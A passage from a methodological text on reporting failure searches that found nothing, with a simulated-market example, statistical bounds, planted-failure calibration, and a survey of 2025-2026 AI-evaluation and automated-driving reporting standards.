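The team can also lower the limit by shortening each search. It made 14,000 runs in 28 searches of 500. If it had split them into 280 searches of 50 runs, all clean, the limit on s would have been about 1.1%. But s would then describe a 50-run search, which may be too short to find anything. Reports should therefore always give the budget of a single search with the percentage.

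s describes how this searcher performs on this market. If every search goes to the same hollow, as in the decoy, s is zero whether the market collapses once in a million days or once in five days.

### The smallest margin and its trend

The smallest margin shows how near the search came to a failure. Suppose the deepest fall in any of the 28 searches was 14%, a margin of 6 percentage points, while the deepest fall in 6,000 random runs was 9%. The optimiser was then at least moving towards deeper falls. If the random runs had produced the deeper fall, the team would have had good reason to suspect that the search wasn't working.

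A margin that combines several quantities can be misleading. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate it. In the aircraft example, the margin is the larger of the excess horizontal and excess vertical separation. Two aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally have a margin of 2,500 whether they are 400 feet apart vertically or 50. If a search brings them to the same altitude, the margin stays at 2,500, although one of the two separations that protected them is gone. Rescaling the variables can help, but the tester may not know their ranges beforehand. A report can avoid some of this trouble by listing both separations next to the margin.

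The trend needs even more care, because the smallest margin found so far can never rise and almost always levels off. In 500 random runs without ties, the smallest margin is equally likely to occur at any position, so there is a 60% chance that no run after the 300th improves on the smallest margin found by then. If 19 of the team's 28 searches made no progress after run 300, random testing would have produced about the same result, so the lack of progress is no sign that the searches had reached the market's worst case.

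If the other nine searches were still finding deeper falls in their last 50 runs, they were probably still making progress when the budget ran out. Random testing would find a deeper fall that late in only 10% of searches, or about three out of 28. The team should then extend the nine searches before it reports anything.

A real plateau can mean that the system has no failures or that the search is stuck, and the margin record looks the same in both cases.

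Further tests can sometimes show why the search reached a plateau. The team can restart from distant points and see whether the new searches end with the same disturbances, and it can also look for a mechanism. If price falls stop at 14% because the simulated exchange halts trading there, for example, prices should fall further when the team switches off the halt. The team would then know why the plateau exists and what might defeat it, such as a delay in the message announcing the halt.

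### A full report on the simulated market

The team's report could read as follows:

> The team searched for price falls of more than 20% within ten simulated minutes in one unchanged version of a market with 1,000 trading agents. It varied outside orders, message delays of up to half a second and withdrawals of single agents. It found no such fall in 6,000 runs drawn independently from the disturbance model, or in 28 independent searches by simulated annealing, each of 500 runs. Every run finished. The deepest fall was 9% in the random runs and 14% in the searches, nine of which were still reaching deeper falls in their last 50 runs. In a separate calibration, colleagues planted one cascade in each of 20 copies of the market, and a single 500-run search per copy found 18 of them.

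Each piece of evidence supports one conclusion and invites another that does not follow. All the limits are at 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Permitted conclusion | Forbidden conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clean random runs | Under the disturbance model, the chance of a collapse is at most 0.0005 per run. | All 20,000 runs were clean, so the chance is at most 0.00015 per run. |
| 28 clean searches of 500 runs | One more search of this kind has at most about a 10% chance of finding a collapse. | A 10% chance per 500 runs means that at most 0.0002 of trading days end in a collapse. |
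| 18 of 20 planted cascades found | One search finds a cascade like those planted at least about 72% of the time. | There is at least a 72% probability that the market cannot collapse. |

The 0.00015 figure comes from putting all 20,000 runs into the binomial bound. Suppose collapses have a probability just above 0.00015 and occur only in conditions the optimiser never tries. The searches are then certain to find no collapse, and the 6,000 random runs will also find none about 41% of the time. A team that pools its runs would therefore announce a false limit about 41% of the time, although it claims to be wrong at most 5% of the time. A chance of 0.0005 per trading day allows a collapse about every eight years, while 0.00015 allows one only about every 27 years.

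The figure of 0.0002 is another form of this mistake. It is roughly the binomial bound for the 14,000 directed runs alone, so it describes days that the optimiser chose.

The 72% is the chance of finding a cascade that exists. The probability that none exists also depends on how likely one seemed before the search. If we treat the 28 searches as no more powerful than one, a reader who thought a cascade was 30% likely would now think it about 11% likely. A reader who started at 90%, perhaps because similar markets have nearly all collapsed, would still be at about 72%. Both results apply only to cascades like those planted.

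The report should state the limits of the permitted conclusions. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can have only 85% confidence that all three are right. The first also depends on the disturbance model, which leaves out shared failures such as a broken data feed.

### Dividing a budget between random tests and search

The team made 30% of its 20,000 runs random. If all 20,000 had been random and clean, it could have reported an upper limit of 0.00015 on p. It could not have reported any limit if it had used every run for search.

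Random tests give a bound that holds for any failure set, including one that no optimiser could find. They can also be used to check the search, as in the comparison of the deepest falls. But they are poor at finding rare failures. If a random run has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing, 6,000 runs have a 45% chance of finding a collapse and 20,000 have an 86% chance. If the chance is one in a million, 20,000 runs would find a collapse only about 2% of the time.

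A search can do much better there, because its chance of reaching a failure doesn't have to fall as the failure becomes less probable under the disturbance model. The team can also study and repair each collapse the search finds, whereas a lower limit on p doesn't change the market.

How to divide the runs depends mostly on the failure rate the team has to demonstrate. If the exchange must show that p is below 0.001, about 3,000 clean random runs are enough, and the team can use the other 17,000 for search. If it must show that p is below one in a million, it needs about three million clean random runs. Since 20,000 runs are far too few for that, the team might as well use almost all of them to look for collapses it can repair.

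A repair restarts the count of random tests, so the team should search and repair first and run the random tests that support the bound last. A few hundred random runs at the beginning are still worthwhile because they expose common failures and mistakes in the simulator with little effort. The team has to set aside the final random runs in advance, or a long series of repairs will use them up.

Within the share for search, a different method would often be a better use of 14,000 runs than another 28 searches by the same method, which would lower the limit on s only from about 10% to about 5% even if all were clean. The calibration was needed to tell whether 28 clean searches were impressive, although up to 10,000 further runs seems a lot for a number that describes only the search.

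The search budget is sometimes better stated in computing time than in runs. Pedrielli and colleagues note that searches guided by a Gaussian process need considerable computation to fit the model and choose the next test, and they recommend such searches where each simulation is computationally demanding. If a simulated trading day takes a fraction of a second, the team might complete many random runs in the time one directed run takes.

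### What recent standards and guidance require

Several documents from 2025 and 2026, especially in AI evaluation, call for parts of this report. Testers looking for a dangerous ability in an AI model often keep changing their instructions and tools to get the best performance they can, which they call elicitation. This is a directed search, and its result is clean if the model never shows the ability.

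*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities that covers much of what a report of a failed search should include. Under this standard, a report should state the model version, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also state which results would "rule out" a capability, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether the testers fixed those conditions in advance. The paper notes the ambiguity of a plateau, in that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation. But the standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and the paper treats red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, as a different method. The standard also assesses only how well developers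 report their tests, not whether the tests or conclusions are sound.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, goes further by addressing how capable the searcher is. Developers who sign it agree to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and to report how they elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources their test teams had. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things.

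That safety margin is the closest thing in these documents to a correction for limited detection power. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. Planted failures would be one way to set it. The measure on estimating risk calls for the probability and severity of harm, and allows a rating such as "moderate". It doesn't specify how a red-team exercise that found nothing should change the estimate.

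*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with contributions from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to label whether each log comes from debugging, development or the final test. It also tells them to keep tuning items separate from those used for the final result, and describes failing to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The same rule should apply to planted failures. If the market team had tuned its optimiser on the 20 planted cascades, finding 18 of them would be weak evidence of its power to find new ones. The document gives no guidance on negative results from red-teaming, because its scope excludes both red-teaming and the interpretation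 of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a draft for comment until March 2026 that covers similar ground and also concerns benchmarks.

Recent rules for driverless vehicles rely on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes two standards that support this approach, and *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim. An assessor who checks each claim separately can easily object to the pooled figure of 0.00015, because the evidence behind it supports a different claim.

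A United Nations forum adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation takes effect in January 2027. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by a company that sells testing software, quotes its main requirements for test evidence. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios and explore the range of possible conditions. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they use to judge whether they have covered the conditions the vehicle is meant to handle. Assessors then check the tests for coverage, consistency and relevance.

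These demands would reveal a search that used all its runs on one kind of storm. But none of the passages quoted in the post deals with a search that found no failure, and a coverage target cannot fill that gap because coverage alone does not bound p. Foretellix also summarises the regulation as meaning that miles driven are not evidence. Taken literally, this would discard useful evidence, because miles driven in ordinary service are the closest thing to random tests outside a simulator. They can therefore support a limit on the failure rate, which a list of covered scenarios can't. The regulation seems less strict than the summary, since in one quoted passage assessors combine results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

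A related proposal from June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Readers need that information to know which disturbances a search could have tried. In the United States, the road-safety regulator NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and possible chapters include safety cases, verification and validation. NHTSA has asked for comments on the topics until 31 July 2027 and intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).
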